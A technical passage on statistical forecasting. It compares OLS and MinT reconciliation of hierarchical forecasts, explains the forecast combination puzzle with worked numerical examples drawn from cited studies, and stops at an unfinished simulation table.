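The firm's squared adjustments sum to 12, so the summed squared error falls by 12 whatever its actual sales turn out to be. The table shows this for two outcomes and also gives the MinT forecasts for error variances of 4, 1 and 1.

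| Outcome (nation, north, south) | Base forecasts 100, 46, 60 | OLS 102, 44, 58 | MinT 104, 45, 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101, 45, 56 | 18 | 6 | 18 |
| 100, 42, 58 | 20 | 8 | 26 |

The guarantee for OLS requires neither unbiased forecasts nor a record of past errors. It holds even if head office's forecasts are very poor, provided that the constraint is true. The firm also knows in advance how much the total squared error will fall, but not how large that error is before reconciliation, so a reduction of 12 could be from 18 or from 1,800.

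But the guarantee covers only the sum. In the second outcome, head office's forecast of 100 was exactly right, and reconciliation replaced it with 102. Improvements in the regional forecasts more than offset this error, but someone who uses only the national figure would have a worse forecast.

It also covers only squared errors measured in units. Suppose sales are 100, 40 and 60, so only the northern forecast was wrong, by 6 units. OLS reconciliation leaves errors of 2, 4 and 2 units. The summed squared error falls from 36 to 24, because squaring gives large errors more weight, but the summed absolute error rises from 6 to 8.

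### What MinT guarantees instead

In the second outcome, MinT raised the summed squared error from 20 to 26. Wickramasuriya (2021), in *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches*, shows why this can happen. Every linear method that keeps unbiased forecasts unbiased moves the base forecasts onto the plane in a fixed direction, and only OLS moves them at a right angle to it. With any other direction, some forecasts end up further from the outcome than they started.

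Panagiotelis and colleagues' result still applies to MinT if distance is measured the way MinT measures it. For the firm, this means dividing the national squared error by the national error variance, 4. In the second outcome, the squared errors then sum to 20 for the base forecasts and 14 for MinT. This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because a firm that cares about errors in units has no reason to give the national squared error only a quarter of its weight.

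MinT has a more useful guarantee, which is that on average it makes no series less accurate. It minimises the error variance of every series at once, so no series has a higher mean squared error than under OLS or in the base forecasts, as Wickramasuriya proves. OLS can give some series a higher mean squared error than their base forecasts. If the national error variance were 10 instead of 4, OLS would lower the summed error variance from 12 to 8 but raise each region's from 1 to 1.67. MinT would lower each region's to 0.92.

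| | OLS | MinT |
|---|---|---|
| What cannot get worse | The sum of squared errors | The mean squared error of each series |
| When it holds | For every outcome | On average over many months |
| What it requires | A true constraint | A true constraint, unbiased base forecasts and the true W |

Wickramasuriya also proves that dropping the unbiasedness requirement can lower the average errors further. Granger and Ramanathan's regression achieved the same kind of gain by no longer requiring the weights to sum to one.

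### One bad forecast

Suppose head office makes a serious mistake and forecasts national sales of 160, while the regions still forecast 46 and 60. The gap is now 54 units, and OLS reconciliation assigns 18 to each forecast:

(160, 46, 60) → (142, 64, 78)

If sales turn out to be 101 in total, 45 in the north and 56 in the south, reconciliation reduces the summed squared error from 3,498 to 2,526, as guaranteed. All of the reduction comes from the total forecast, whose error falls from 59 units to 41. The northern error grows from 1 unit to 19 and the southern error from 4 to 22, so two good forecasts are no longer useful.

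MinT helps if head office has a record of unreliable forecasts. With a national error variance of 400 and regional variances of 1, each regional forecast rises by only 0.13 units. With the old national variance of 4, the reconciled forecasts are 124 nationally and 55 and 69 for the regions. MinT therefore offers little protection against a new kind of mistake, such as a typing error or a model that has just stopped working. A gap of 54 units is reason enough for the firm to look for the cause, since it is 22 times the gap's standard deviation under the old variances.

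Wang, Hyndman and Wickramasuriya (2025) studied poor base forecasts in *Optimal forecast reconciliation with time series selection*. Wang's slides of the same title report a simulation with a total, two middle series and four bottom series, in which the forecasts of the total were poor. Over 16 quarters, OLS lowered the root mean squared error for the total by 30.1% but raised it by 25.1% for the middle series and 13.7% for the bottom ones. MinT lowered it by 51.6% for the total and raised it by no more than 0.2% elsewhere. The model for the total had also made large errors in the past, so MinT gave its forecasts little weight.

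Correcting known biases before reconciling also helps. Panagiotelis and colleagues found, in data on Australian tourism, that doing both gave better forecasts than doing either alone.

### Holding trusted forecasts fixed

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal reconciliation with immutable forecasts*, let the forecaster choose some forecasts that reconciliation must not change. The method then adjusts the others as little as possible, again measuring distance with a matrix such as W. Unlike in Hollyman and colleagues' sets, the fixed forecasts need not all come from one level of the hierarchy. If the base forecasts are unbiased, the reconciled forecasts are too.

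The forecaster cannot hold every forecast fixed. The firm may fix any two of its three, but fixing all three would leave no forecast to adjust to close the gap. In a larger hierarchy, the forecaster also cannot fix a region and all its districts, unless the district forecasts already add up to the region's. Zhang and colleagues show that, in general, the fixed series must belong to a minimal set from which the forecaster can calculate all the others.

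With a national forecast of 160, fixing both regional forecasts gives the bottom-up result of 106 for the country, 46 for the north and 60 for the south. Fixing only the northern forecast is riskier, because under OLS the other two forecasts then share the whole gap, which gives 133, 46 and 87. This protects the northern forecast but makes the southern one even worse than the 78 it had before.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated series, with one kind of model for the total and a less suitable kind for the rest. MinT reconciliation raised the total's root mean squared error from 21.4 to 22.1. Holding the total fixed kept that error at 21.4 and gave slightly better bottom-level forecasts, with an error of 7.53 compared with 7.63 for MinT and 7.70 for the base forecasts. When a more suitable model produced all the forecasts, MinT performed almost the same with or without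 the total fixed.

Their second test used sales of 1,905 food items at a Chinese online retailer during eight promotions. They held fixed the forecasts for total sales, for items that seldom sell and for items with more than a year of data. The table gives the mean absolute scaled error, which divides each series' error by that of a simple benchmark so that large and small series are comparable. All reconciled results exclude negative forecasts. "Variance weights" means MinT with the covariances set to zero.

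| Series | Base forecasts | OLS | OLS, some forecasts fixed | Variance weights | Variance weights, some forecasts fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 2.94 | 2.92 | 2.94 | 2.77 | 2.94 |
| Subcategories | 2.66 | 48.84 | 4.94 | 2.40 | 2.47 |
| Newer items | 2.04 | 2.70 | 4.31 | 1.83 | 1.88 |
| Items that seldom sell | 0.11 | 15.43 | 0.11 | 1.52 | 0.11 |
| Items with over a year of data | 1.08 | 1.48 | 1.08 | 1.19 | 1.08 |

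OLS reconciliation made forecasts for the small series much less accurate. This does not contradict its guarantee, which applies to errors measured in units. An adjustment that is trivial for the total can be many times the normal sales of an item that rarely sells.

Fixing forecasts protected the forecasts for items that seldom sell, but under OLS it made the forecasts for newer items worse, for the same reason that the southern forecast got worse in the firm's case. With variance weights, fixing forecasts avoided any loss of accuracy compared with the base forecasts, but it gave up the improvement in the total and some of the improvement in the subcategories and newer items.

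### Leaving poor forecasts out

Wang, Hyndman and Wickramasuriya take the opposite approach and ignore forecasts that reduce accuracy overall. Their method still produces a forecast for each series whose original forecast it ignores, but calculates it from the remaining forecasts. If the firm ignores head office's 160, its national forecast becomes 106. The forecaster must keep at least as many forecasts as there are bottom-level series, and the ones kept must be enough to calculate the rest.

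The method chooses forecasts automatically by solving the usual reconciliation problem with a penalty for using each forecast, so it keeps a forecast only if its benefit outweighs the penalty. One version applies a fixed penalty for each forecast used. Another, the lasso, applies a larger penalty to larger multipliers. In the simulation with a poor total, plain OLS raised the bottom-level error by 13.7%. The increase was 10.9% for OLS with the fixed penalty and 0.4% with the lasso.

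Wang also reports results for a year of monthly forecasts on two Australian datasets, given as changes in average root mean squared error relative to the base forecasts. The selective versions of OLS and MinT use the fixed penalty.

| Method | Unemployment | Tourism |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | −9.3% | +8.5% |
| OLS | +1.1% | −3.6% |
| OLS, selective | −3.8% | −6.5% |
| MinT | −3.1% | +0.4% |
| MinT, selective | −6.1% | −3.3% |
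| Lasso regression on past outcomes | −13.2% | −6.7% |

Selection improved both OLS and MinT in both datasets. The lasso version of OLS, which had done very well in the simulation, gave the same results as plain OLS in both. Another method performed best. It estimates all the multipliers from past forecasts and outcomes and doesn't require unbiasedness. For unemployment it used only 11 of the 63 base forecasts.

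Each dataset had only one test year, so the ranking may not hold in other years. The bottom-up method lowered the average error for unemployment here, but raised it sharply in Li and colleagues' test.

### Identities that are not exactly true

All the guarantees assume that the outcome satisfies the constraint. National accounts often violate this assumption. The published income and spending measures of US GDP differ by a statistical discrepancy, so forecasts of them should differ too.

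In the triangle example, suppose some of the firm's sales have no recorded region or appear in both regions' records, so the published regional figures don't add up to the published total. OLS reduces the forecasts' gap from −6 to zero, when it should leave a gap equal to the real discrepancy. If the real discrepancy is −2, as with sales of 101, 45 and 58, the summed squared error still falls, from 6 to 2. If it is −4, the error rises by 4. In general, OLS reduces the error when the real discrepancy is closer to zero than to the forecasts' gap.

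A forecaster who expects a discrepancy can add it as another series. The constraint becomes spending measure − income measure − discrepancy = 0, which is true by definition. The discrepancy then needs its own forecast, and its past average may be enough.

The components of chain-linked volumes fail to add up to the total even without measurement error. These volumes measure real growth by valuing each year's output at the previous year's prices and multiplying the yearly growth rates together. Dumagan (2010), in *Computing Additive Chained Volume Measures of GDP Subaggregates*, notes that the components fail to add up in every country that uses such measures for GDP. *Price and Volume Measures*, a chapter of the IMF's guidance on quarterly accounts, lists this among the problems statisticians have to deal with.

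Take an economy that produces only apples and pears:

| Year | Apples | Pears | Price of apples | Price of pears | Chain-linked total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | – | – | 45 |

At year 1 prices, output grows by 50% in the second year, from 20 to 30, so the chain-linked total rises from 30 to 45. But the chain-linked volumes of apples and pears are 40 and 10, which sum to 50. If a forecaster predicted all three figures perfectly, adjusting them to add up would make at least one of them wrong.

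For an index of this kind, the correct constraint for year 2 is total = 0.75 × apples + 1.5 × pears. The multipliers depend only on year 1 figures, so a forecaster at the end of year 1 can use them in C. The forecaster can also reconcile forecasts of the values in current prices, which add up. Dumagan derives volume measures that are additive by construction.

Identities that involve products raise a further difficulty, because the most accurate forecasts may not satisfy them. *Coherence is not enough* describes two equally likely futures for a labour market. In one, 10 of 100 workers are unemployed, a rate of 10%. In the other, 40 of 200 are unemployed, a rate of 20%. The forecasts with the lowest expected squared errors are the averages: 25 unemployed, 150 workers and a rate of 15%. But 25 out of 150 is 16.7%, and any adjustment that makes the three forecasts consistent raises the expected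 squared error.

Such identities produce a curved surface, where Pythagoras's theorem no longer applies. Nespoli and colleagues prove that moving to the nearest coherent point cannot raise the summed squared error if the surface curves away from the base forecasts everywhere. If it curves towards them, the error may rise. In their example of a quantity and its square, the best separate forecasts always fall on the side where the error may rise or on the curve itself. *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints* adds that unbiased base forecasts may become biased after reconciliation.

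## When the weights have to be estimated

Bates and Granger's weights and MinT are optimal only if the firm knows the true error variances and covariances. In practice it has to estimate them from past errors, and with monthly data it collects only twelve sets of errors a year.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Combinations with estimated weights often do worse than a simple average. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in a 2004 study of output growth in seven countries. It is puzzling because Bates and Granger's method allows equal weights, so the true best weights cannot do worse than a simple average.

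Researchers reported this finding before it had a name. Clemen's 1989 review, which has an annotated bibliography of more than 200 works, reports that in many studies the simple average "performed best or almost best". It also describes the M-competition of 1982, in which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues compared forecasting methods on 1,001 economic series. The simple average was the more accurate of the two combination methods they tried.

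Simple averages have stayed competitive since then. Wang and colleagues report that in the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 series, an equal-weight combination came third for yearly series and the median of four simple models came sixth for point forecasts. The second most accurate method used unequal weights, but it learned from the whole collection how to weight nine forecasting methods using 42 features of a series. It therefore did not have to estimate weights from each series' own short record.

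Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, ran a similar test on forecasts made by people, using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey on the US economy. The test used 9,015 groups of three forecasters who had predicted real GDP for at least 15 of the same quarters. Elliott estimated the weights from the first two thirds of each group's record and tested them on the last third. Equal weights were more accurate than the estimated weights in over half of the groups.

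Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts – On Why Averaging Beats Optimal Linear Weights*, ran a similar test on 6,648 groups with more than 40 quarters in common. Equal weights did better in about half. The two tests' results differ in the expected direction, since longer records should favour estimated weights, but the tests also covered different years. The same forecasters appear in many groups, so the groups in each test are not independent trials.

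### What a wrong weight costs

Suppose head office's error variance is 4, the consultant's is 5 and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The best weight on head office's forecast is 0.61, which gives a combined variance of 3.31. Equal weights give 3.37, which is only slightly higher.

To see why, suppose the firm gives head office a weight that is δ too high. The combined error then changes by δ(e₁ − e₂). At the best weights, the combined error has the same covariance with e₁ as with e₂, so it is uncorrelated with their difference and the two variances add:

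combined variance = minimum variance + δ² × Var(e₁ − e₂)

In this example, Var(e₁ − e₂) is 4 + 5 − 2 × 2.24 = 4.53. Equal weights differ from the best weights by 0.11, so they add only 0.11² × 4.53 = 0.055 to the combined forecast's error variance.

An estimated weight also differs from the optimal weight. The consultant's weight is a regression slope, and with T independent past errors its variance is roughly the minimum variance divided by T × Var(e₁ − e₂). Multiplying by Var(e₁ − e₂) gives the expected increase in error variance from estimating the weight, which is roughly the minimum variance divided by T. For m forecasts, Elliott and Liao give this increase as (m − 1)/T times the minimum variance.

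| Past errors | Standard deviation of the estimated weight | Expected combined variance |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.25 | 3.59 |
| 24 | 0.17 | 3.45 |
| 60 | 0.11 | 3.37 |
| 120 | 0.08 | 3.34 |
| 240 | 0.06 | 3.33 |
| No limit | 0 | 3.31 |

Estimating the weight gives better forecasts than equal weights only after about 60 past errors, or five years of monthly data. Even a perfect weight would reduce the error variance by less than 2% compared with equal weights. The calculation assumes that errors are independent from month to month and that neither forecaster gets better or worse.

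The result is very different when one forecaster is much better than the other. With error variances of 4 and 9 and a correlation of 0.2, equal weights add 0.59 to the minimum variance of 3.26, and estimated weights outperform equal weights within the first year.

The amount of data the firm needs also depends on how predictable sales are. Suppose an unpredictable part of sales adds 10 to both error variances in the first example, making them 14 and 15. The best weight is still 0.61, and equal weights still add only 0.055 to the minimum variance. But that minimum is now 13.3, so each estimate of the weight is much noisier, and the firm needs about 240 past errors, or 20 years of data, to break even.

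### Treating the weight as random

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed the puzzle to this estimation error. They supported the explanation with simulations and a re-examination of a study by Stock and Watson. They also endorsed the common advice to ignore the covariances between forecast errors when estimating weights.

In the example with variances of 4 and 5, ignoring the covariance gives a weight of 5/9, or 0.56, which raises the error variance only 0.014 above the minimum. The estimated weight also has about half the standard deviation it has when the covariance is estimated. If the errors are normal, this simpler weight beats equal weights after about 20 past errors, compared with about 60 when the covariance is estimated too. Estimating the covariance becomes worthwhile only after about 180.

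Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, put the explanation into a general theory. Bates and Granger treated the weight as fixed when they derived the combined variance, but an estimated weight is random because it depends on the sample of past errors. If the weight is independent of the forecasts, its randomness adds Var(w) × Var(ŷ₁ − ŷ₂) to the combined variance. This is the earlier formula for the increase in variance, averaged over all the samples the firm might have had.

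If the estimated weight is related to the forecasts, the combination can also be biased, even when both forecasts are unbiased. Suppose head office's forecast is 5 units above the consultant's half the time and gets a weight of 0.6, and is 5 units below the other half and gets a weight of 0.4. The combined forecast is then 3 units above the consultant's half the time and 2 units below it the other half, so it is too high by 0.5 units on average.

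Claeskens and colleagues checked the theory with a million simulated samples for each setting. Each value of the series was φ₁ times the previous value plus φ₂ times the one before that, plus a random shock. One forecast used only the latest value and the other only the value before it. There were 30 observations for estimating the weights. The table shows the error variance of the combined forecast.

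| φ₁, φ₂ | Equal weights | Weights from variances alone | Estimated optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4 | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| 0.5, −0.4 | 1.165 | 1.165 | 1.202 |
| 0.5, −0.8 | 1.772 | 1.675 | 1.672 |
| 0.5, −0.9 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

In the first row, the two forecasts are equally accurate, so equal weights are optimal. Estimating the weight raises the variance by 3.5%, close to the 1/30 given by the formula. In the last row, one forecast is much better than the other, and estimating the weight lowers the variance by almost 16%. Weights based on variances alone achieve most of that reduction and barely raise the variance when equal weights are optimal. The bias was negligible throughout.

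Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Zischke and co-authors that seems to reach the opposite conclusion. They find that in large samples, all the variability in the combination's performance comes from estimating the models and none from estimating the weights. The two results may be compatible. The loss from missing the best weight by δ depends on δ², so it shrinks quickly as the record grows, but 30 observations is not a large sample.

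The way researchers measure accuracy may also explain some of the puzzle. Chan and Pauwels (2015), in *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?*, simulated a series and averaged two flawed forecasts of it. Over test periods of only five observations, the average appeared to beat forecasts from the true model more than 40% of the time, although the difference was statistically significant in fewer than 4% of cases. Such noise often makes the worse method win, but it does not explain why equal weights would win more than half the time, because it can also favour estimated weights.

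### When the best weights would gain a lot

Estimation error explains the puzzle only if the best weights would improve little on equal weights even if the forecaster knew them. Elliott therefore asked how large the improvement can be.

Equal weights are exactly optimal whenever every row of the error covariance matrix has the same sum, even if the correlations differ. For example, four equally accurate forecasters might form two pairs, with a high correlation within each pair and a lower one between the pairs. Every row of the matrix then contains the same four numbers in a different order, so each forecaster should get a weight of one quarter.

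Professional forecasters come fairly close to this. Of 1,229 pairs in the survey, only one had negatively correlated errors, and the two forecasters in a pair usually had similar error variances. Elliott suggests that forecasters miss the same unpredictable events, observe similar information and tend to leave the survey if they do badly.

Elliott and Liao looked for the case in which equal weights do worst compared with the optimal weights, assuming equal error variances, no negative correlations and no negative optimal weights. In that case, some of the forecasters are nearly copies of one another and add nothing to the average of the rest. For example, if five of seven consultants use almost the same model, equal weighting gives that model five sevenths of the total weight, while the optimal weights are zero for those five and one half for each of the other two.

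They simulated this case and others with 100 past errors. The unpredictable part of the outcome had a variance of 1, and each forecaster's own error added another 1. The last column shows Elliott and Liao's proposed method, which averages the forecasts of the subset of forecasters whose average was most accurate in the past.

| Seven forecasters | Best weights, known | Best weights, estimated | Equal weights | Best subset, estimated |
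|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two useful, five near-copies | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.71 | 1.53 |
| Six useful, one redundant | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.18 | 1.23 |
| Random correlations, no negative optimal weights | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| Random correlations, negative weights possible | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

Equal weights beat the estimated weights in the second and third rows. Estimated weights do better in the fourth row, where the best weights need not all be positive. The explanation therefore depends on what kinds of forecasters are available. The survey evidence supports the explanation for professional economists, but a firm that combines a careful statistical model with a rough rule of thumb has less reason to expect equal weights to do well.

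### Newer answers to the puzzle

Some recent methods are designed to reduce estimation error by estimating fewer numbers. Wang and colleagues describe a procedure by Diebold and Shin that first drops some forecasts and then makes the weights on the rest more equal. Liu and Vasnev's correction of the airline average also requires fewer estimates, because it corrects one average instead of many separate forecasts.

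*The Simulacrum* (2026) replaces the short record with artificial series, made by mixing exponential smoothing and Box-Jenkins processes with randomly drawn weights. The simulation sets these weights, so they are known, and a neural network can learn to infer them from a series. The user needs no record of past forecast errors, but the inferred weights will be good only if the real series resembles the simulated ones.

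### Thousands of covariances

Reconciliation usually requires many more estimates than combination. Nguyen and colleagues use a system of 112 Australian tourism series: a national total, 7 states and territories, 27 zones and 77 regions. The system's error covariance matrix contains 112 variances and 6,216 covariances, or 6,328 numbers to estimate. Their first estimates use 120 months of data, which provide 13,440 errors, only about two for each number estimated.

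The formula for the accuracy lost by estimating combination weights gives an idea of the consequences. Each region has its own base forecast and another independent forecast from each of the 35 sums in the hierarchy. Choosing weights for these 36 forecasts means estimating 35 numbers from 120 months of data. Nguyen and colleagues show that MinT with the sample covariance matrix estimates them by regressing each region's forecast error on the 35 gaps between the forecast of each sum and the total of the forecasts for its regions.

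Estimating the weights increases the error variance by approximately 35/120, or 29% of the minimum variance. This approximation is too low with so many weights, and for independent normal errors the increase is 42%. MinT with the true matrix would therefore have to reduce a region's error variance by about 29% for MinT with the estimated matrix to match the region's base forecast.

### From OLS to the full matrix

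Forecasters usually simplify the matrix instead of estimating every entry freely. The table shows the standard choices that Li and colleagues list. The last column applies them to the firm's forecasts of 100, 46 and 60, with true error variances of 4, 1 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between the two regional errors.

| Method | What it ignores | Numbers to estimate for 112 series | Firm's reconciled forecasts |
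|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | All differences in accuracy and all covariances | 0 | 102, 44, 58 |
| Variances set by the number of parts | Actual accuracy and all covariances | 0 | 103, 44.5, 58.5 |
| Variance weights | All covariances | 112 | 104, 45, 59 |
| Shrinkage, covariances cut by 40% | Part of every covariance | 6,328 and the size of the cut | 103.6, 44.8, 58.8 |
| Full sample matrix | Nothing, but treats the estimates as exact | 6,328 | 103.4, 44.7, 58.7 |

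The second method assumes that the errors of the most detailed forecasts are independent and have the same variance. The variance for a sum is then proportional to the number of detailed series in it, so the firm's variances are 2, 1 and 1.

Shrinkage multiplies every estimated covariance by the same fraction and leaves the variances unchanged. A fraction of one gives the full sample matrix, and a fraction of zero gives variance weights. The fraction is usually calculated from the data with a formula. As long as it is below one and every variance is positive, the shrunk matrix has an inverse, even if there are more series than months of data.

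Shrinking the matrix also restrains the reconciliation weights. *Online forecast reconciliation using linear models* (2026) cites a proof by Møller and co-authors that this shrinkage is equivalent to starting with a prior belief about the weights and updating it with past data. Some researchers shrink the matrix towards two simpler versions at once, but *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2025) reports that this either improves little on ordinary shrinkage or takes much more computation.

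The same paper notes that there is no standard way to estimate the matrix for forecasts more than one period ahead. Wickramasuriya describes the usual assumption that all the variances and covariances grow by the same factor. The factor then has no effect on the reconciled forecasts. The assumption fails if, for example, regional errors become more correlated at longer horizons.

*Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation* (2025) defines a set of plausible matrices instead of relying on a single estimate, and chooses the reconciliation whose worst result over that set is best.

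### Equal weights and OLS as defaults

Equal weights and OLS reconciliation can both be used without data on past forecast errors, but they rest on different assumptions. Using equal weights assumes that the models are interchangeable, which is often nearly true because they forecast the same series and a firm tends to stop using models that do badly.

OLS treats the forecast errors of a national total and a small region as equally large, which is rarely true. If 77 regional forecasts have independent errors, each with a variance of 1, their sum has an error variance of 77. A direct national forecast might have a lower error variance than that, but it is very unlikely to be as low as 1.

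The firm can therefore gain from estimation much sooner in reconciliation than in the combination example. With independent errors and variances of 4, 1 and 1, OLS gives a summed error variance of 4, compared with a minimum of 3 for MinT with the true matrix. Estimating the weights by regression adds about 3/(T − 2) to this minimum if the errors are normal, so the firm breaks even after about five months. In a large hierarchy, OLS may do just as poorly, but there are many more weights to estimate.

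Variance weights ignore covariances, which works well in combination, but in a hierarchy many small covariances can add up to a large error. For example, a national total might be the sum of 77 regions, with no levels in between. Each regional forecast has an error variance of 1, and each pair of regional errors has a correlation of only 0.05. The sum of the regional forecasts then has an error variance of about 370, compared with 77 if the covariances are ignored. If the national forecast has an independent error with a variance of 100, variance weights give it less weight than the regional sum, even though it is more accurate.

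| Method | Weight on the regional total | True error variance of the reconciled national forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No reconciliation | 0 | 100 |
| OLS | 0.01 | 97.5 |
| Variance weights | 0.56 | 136.9 |
| Covariances cut by half | 0.31 | 83.1 |
| True matrix | 0.21 | 78.7 |

Reconciling with variance weights makes the national forecast less accurate, because these weights greatly overstate the reliability of the regional total. OLS avoids this only because it hardly changes the national forecast. Shrinkage does almost as well as the true covariance matrix, even though it halves every covariance.

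### Does the puzzle carry over to reconciliation?

There is little direct evidence on this question, and the indirect evidence conflicts. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) reports that shrinkage usually performed best when Wickramasuriya and colleagues compared ways to approximate the matrix in 2019. But *Scaleable Dynamic Forecast Reconciliation* (2024) says that in the literature, OLS and variance weights often come close to or exceed the accuracy of MinT with shrinkage. In that paper's own experiments, shrinkage generally improved the forecasts.

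The Australian tests on unemployment, electricity and tourism are just as mixed, since neither OLS nor MinT was consistently the more accurate.

None of these comparisons isolates the accuracy lost by estimating the weights. OLS might do better because the estimated covariances were poor, because the base forecasts were biased, or because the errors changed over time. A direct test would keep the base forecasts the same and vary only the number of past errors used to estimate W.

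A forecaster who chooses OLS for its accuracy also can't use its matrix to judge how uncertain the forecasts are. The scaleable reconciliation paper found that error variances calculated this way were essentially meaningless. For the firm, setting W to the identity matrix gives an error variance of 0.67 for every reconciled forecast, whether the base forecasts' true error variances are 4, 1 and 1 or 400, 100 and 100.

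Li and colleagues' method comes closest to applying the puzzle's lesson to reconciliation. It can add a penalty that pulls the weights on each detailed series' direct and indirect forecasts towards being equal. Li and colleagues report that the wider framework is competitive with existing methods and can improve accuracy.

But equal weights are a poor target here, because the indirect forecasts are usually less accurate than the direct one and share some errors. In the example with four districts, equal weights on the four forecasts of coastal sales give an error variance of 1.125, compared with 1 for the coastal district's own base forecast and 0.62 for the best weights.

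## Whether the gain comes from the constraint or from shared information

When reconciled forecasts are more accurate than base forecasts, researchers usually credit the constraint, but Nguyen and colleagues question this explanation because each base forecast in most published tests uses only its own series' history. Reconciliation then also pools information, as Bates and Granger's average does, and the pooling could improve accuracy by itself.

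### Ideal forecasts already add up

Suppose one person has all the firm's data and uses them perfectly. If squared errors measure the loss, the best forecast of each series is its expected value given the data. Expected values add up, so the national forecast equals the northern forecast plus the southern one without any adjustment. This is true even if the information is poor, as long as all three forecasts use the same information.

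A gap such as the firm's −6 therefore means that the forecasters had different information or that at least one of them used their information badly. Granger used the same logic when he remarked that averaging two forecasts based on the same information helps only if both were suboptimal.

Forecasters can also have different information without producing a gap. Suppose both regions normally sell 50 units, and next month's advertising will raise sales to 55 in the north and 60 in the south, but only the southern team knows about it. The northern team forecasts 50, the southern team forecasts 60, and head office adds these to get 110. The forecasts are coherent, so OLS and MinT leave them unchanged, although the best forecasts are 55 for the north, 60 for the south and 115 for the total. A firm with a long enough record could discover that northern sales exceeded the northern forecast whenever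 the southern forecast was high.

### What MinT assumes about the data

MinT is optimal if the base forecasts are *conditionally unbiased*, which means that their errors average zero given everything in the information set. Nguyen and colleagues write this as

ŷ = E(y | past of all series) + ε

where ε is noise that nobody could predict from the past of any series. If this holds, no forecast contains useful information that the others lack. They differ only in their noise, and any gain from reconciliation comes from using the constraint to cancel some of it.

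In the advertising example, the northern forecast is conditionally biased, because its error averages 5 when the southern forecast is 60. It could still be unbiased in the ordinary sense, if months with little advertising offset months with a lot.

A forecast that uses only its own series' history can meet the condition only if the other series' past would not improve it. In econometric terms, no series may "Granger-cause" another. Nguyen and colleagues say this was true at only one setting in the simulations that Wickramasuriya and colleagues published with MinT in 2019, and that it is very unlikely in real data. Di Modica, Pinson and Ben Taieb, in *Online Forecast Reconciliation in Wind Power Prediction*, also call the unbiasedness assumptions behind most reconciliation methods unrealistic.

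### Regressing every series on all the forecasts

Nguyen and colleagues propose a method they call information combination. The firm uses data from past months to regress national sales on all three base forecasts, then does the same for northern sales and for southern sales. This is Granger and Ramanathan's regression, except that the forecasts are of different series.

Suppose the regressions give the following multipliers:

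| Series | × national forecast | × northern forecast | × southern forecast | New forecast from 100, 46 and 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 45.2 |
| South | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.70 | 57.4 |
| Nation | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 102.6 |

The new forecasts add up, although the firm ran three separate regressions and imposed no constraint. Each national multiplier is the sum of the two regional ones. To see why, let X be the table of past base forecasts, with one row per month, and let y be the list of past sales in one series. The least-squares multipliers are

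b = (X′X)⁻¹X′y

The matrix in front of y depends only on the forecasts, so it is the same in all three regressions. Past national sales were northern plus southern sales in every month, so multiplying national sales by this matrix gives the northern multipliers plus the southern ones. The same reasoning holds for any linear constraint, provided every regression uses the same forecasts and months.

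MinT uses less information than the regression. As its regression form shows, it corrects each forecast using only the gap between each total's forecast and the sum of its parts' forecasts. The firm has only one such gap. If its forecasts are 100, 46 and 60 in one month and 200, 96 and 110 in another, the gap is 6 in both months, so MinT makes the same adjustments. The regression can adjust the two months differently because it uses the forecasts themselves.

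Wickramasuriya had already studied the regression without penalties in 2021. Nguyen and colleagues interpret it in terms of information and add penalties that make the method usable in large hierarchies.

### Why the regression needs a penalty

Base forecasts of linked series are nearly redundant. If the firm's forecasts always added up exactly, the national forecast would add no information to the other two, and infinitely many sets of multipliers would fit the past equally well. If the forecasts almost add up, one set of multipliers fits best, but its values depend heavily on chance.

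Large hierarchies also have too many forecasts for the amount of data available. With 112 series, each regression estimates 112 multipliers from 120 monthly observations. The calculation that gave a 42% increase in error variance for 35 weights gives an error variance 17 times the minimum for 112 multipliers.

*Ridge regression* reduces the problem by adding a penalty for large squared multipliers, which pulls them all towards zero. The multipliers become

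b = (X′X + νD)⁻¹X′y

where ν sets the strength of the penalty and D is a diagonal matrix that can allow for the different sizes of the series. The matrix in front of y is still the same for every series if ν and D are, so the forecasts still add up. If the firm first subtracts each series' average, the penalty pulls the forecasts towards past averages instead of towards zero. Past averages add up too.

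A *lasso* penalty can drop some forecasts by setting their multipliers to exactly zero. A separate lasso for each series would generally destroy coherence, because the northern regression might drop a forecast that the southern one kept. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a multivariate lasso, which keeps or drops each forecast for all the series at once, preserves coherence.

They also suggest a new way to apply shrinkage in MinT. Forecasters usually shrink the covariance matrix of all the base forecast errors, which has 6,328 separate entries for 112 series. Since MinT uses only the gaps, it would be enough to shrink the covariance matrix of the 35 gaps, which has 630 separate entries. They do not test this version.

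### A simulation with three series

To separate the effect of information from other influences, Nguyen and colleagues simulated total sales as the sum of sales in two regions. Sales in both regions depend on a hidden factor, which could represent the state of the economy. Each month the factor equals 60% of its previous value plus a random shock. Sales in each region equal 1 plus 0.8 times the factor plus a shock specific to that region. All the shocks are independent and have a variance of 1.

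In the first case, each base forecast is the best possible one using only the past values of its own series. The forecasters know the true parameters, so there is no estimation error. The national forecast gives the latest national figure a weight of 0.36, while each regional forecast gives the latest regional figure a weight of 0.27, so the regional forecasts do not sum to the national forecast.

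In the second case, one region's forecaster already knows next month's value of the factor. The other two forecasts are unchanged. The table shows the summed mean squared error over 10,000 one-month-ahead forecasts.

| Method | Each forecaster uses one history | One forecaster has inside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
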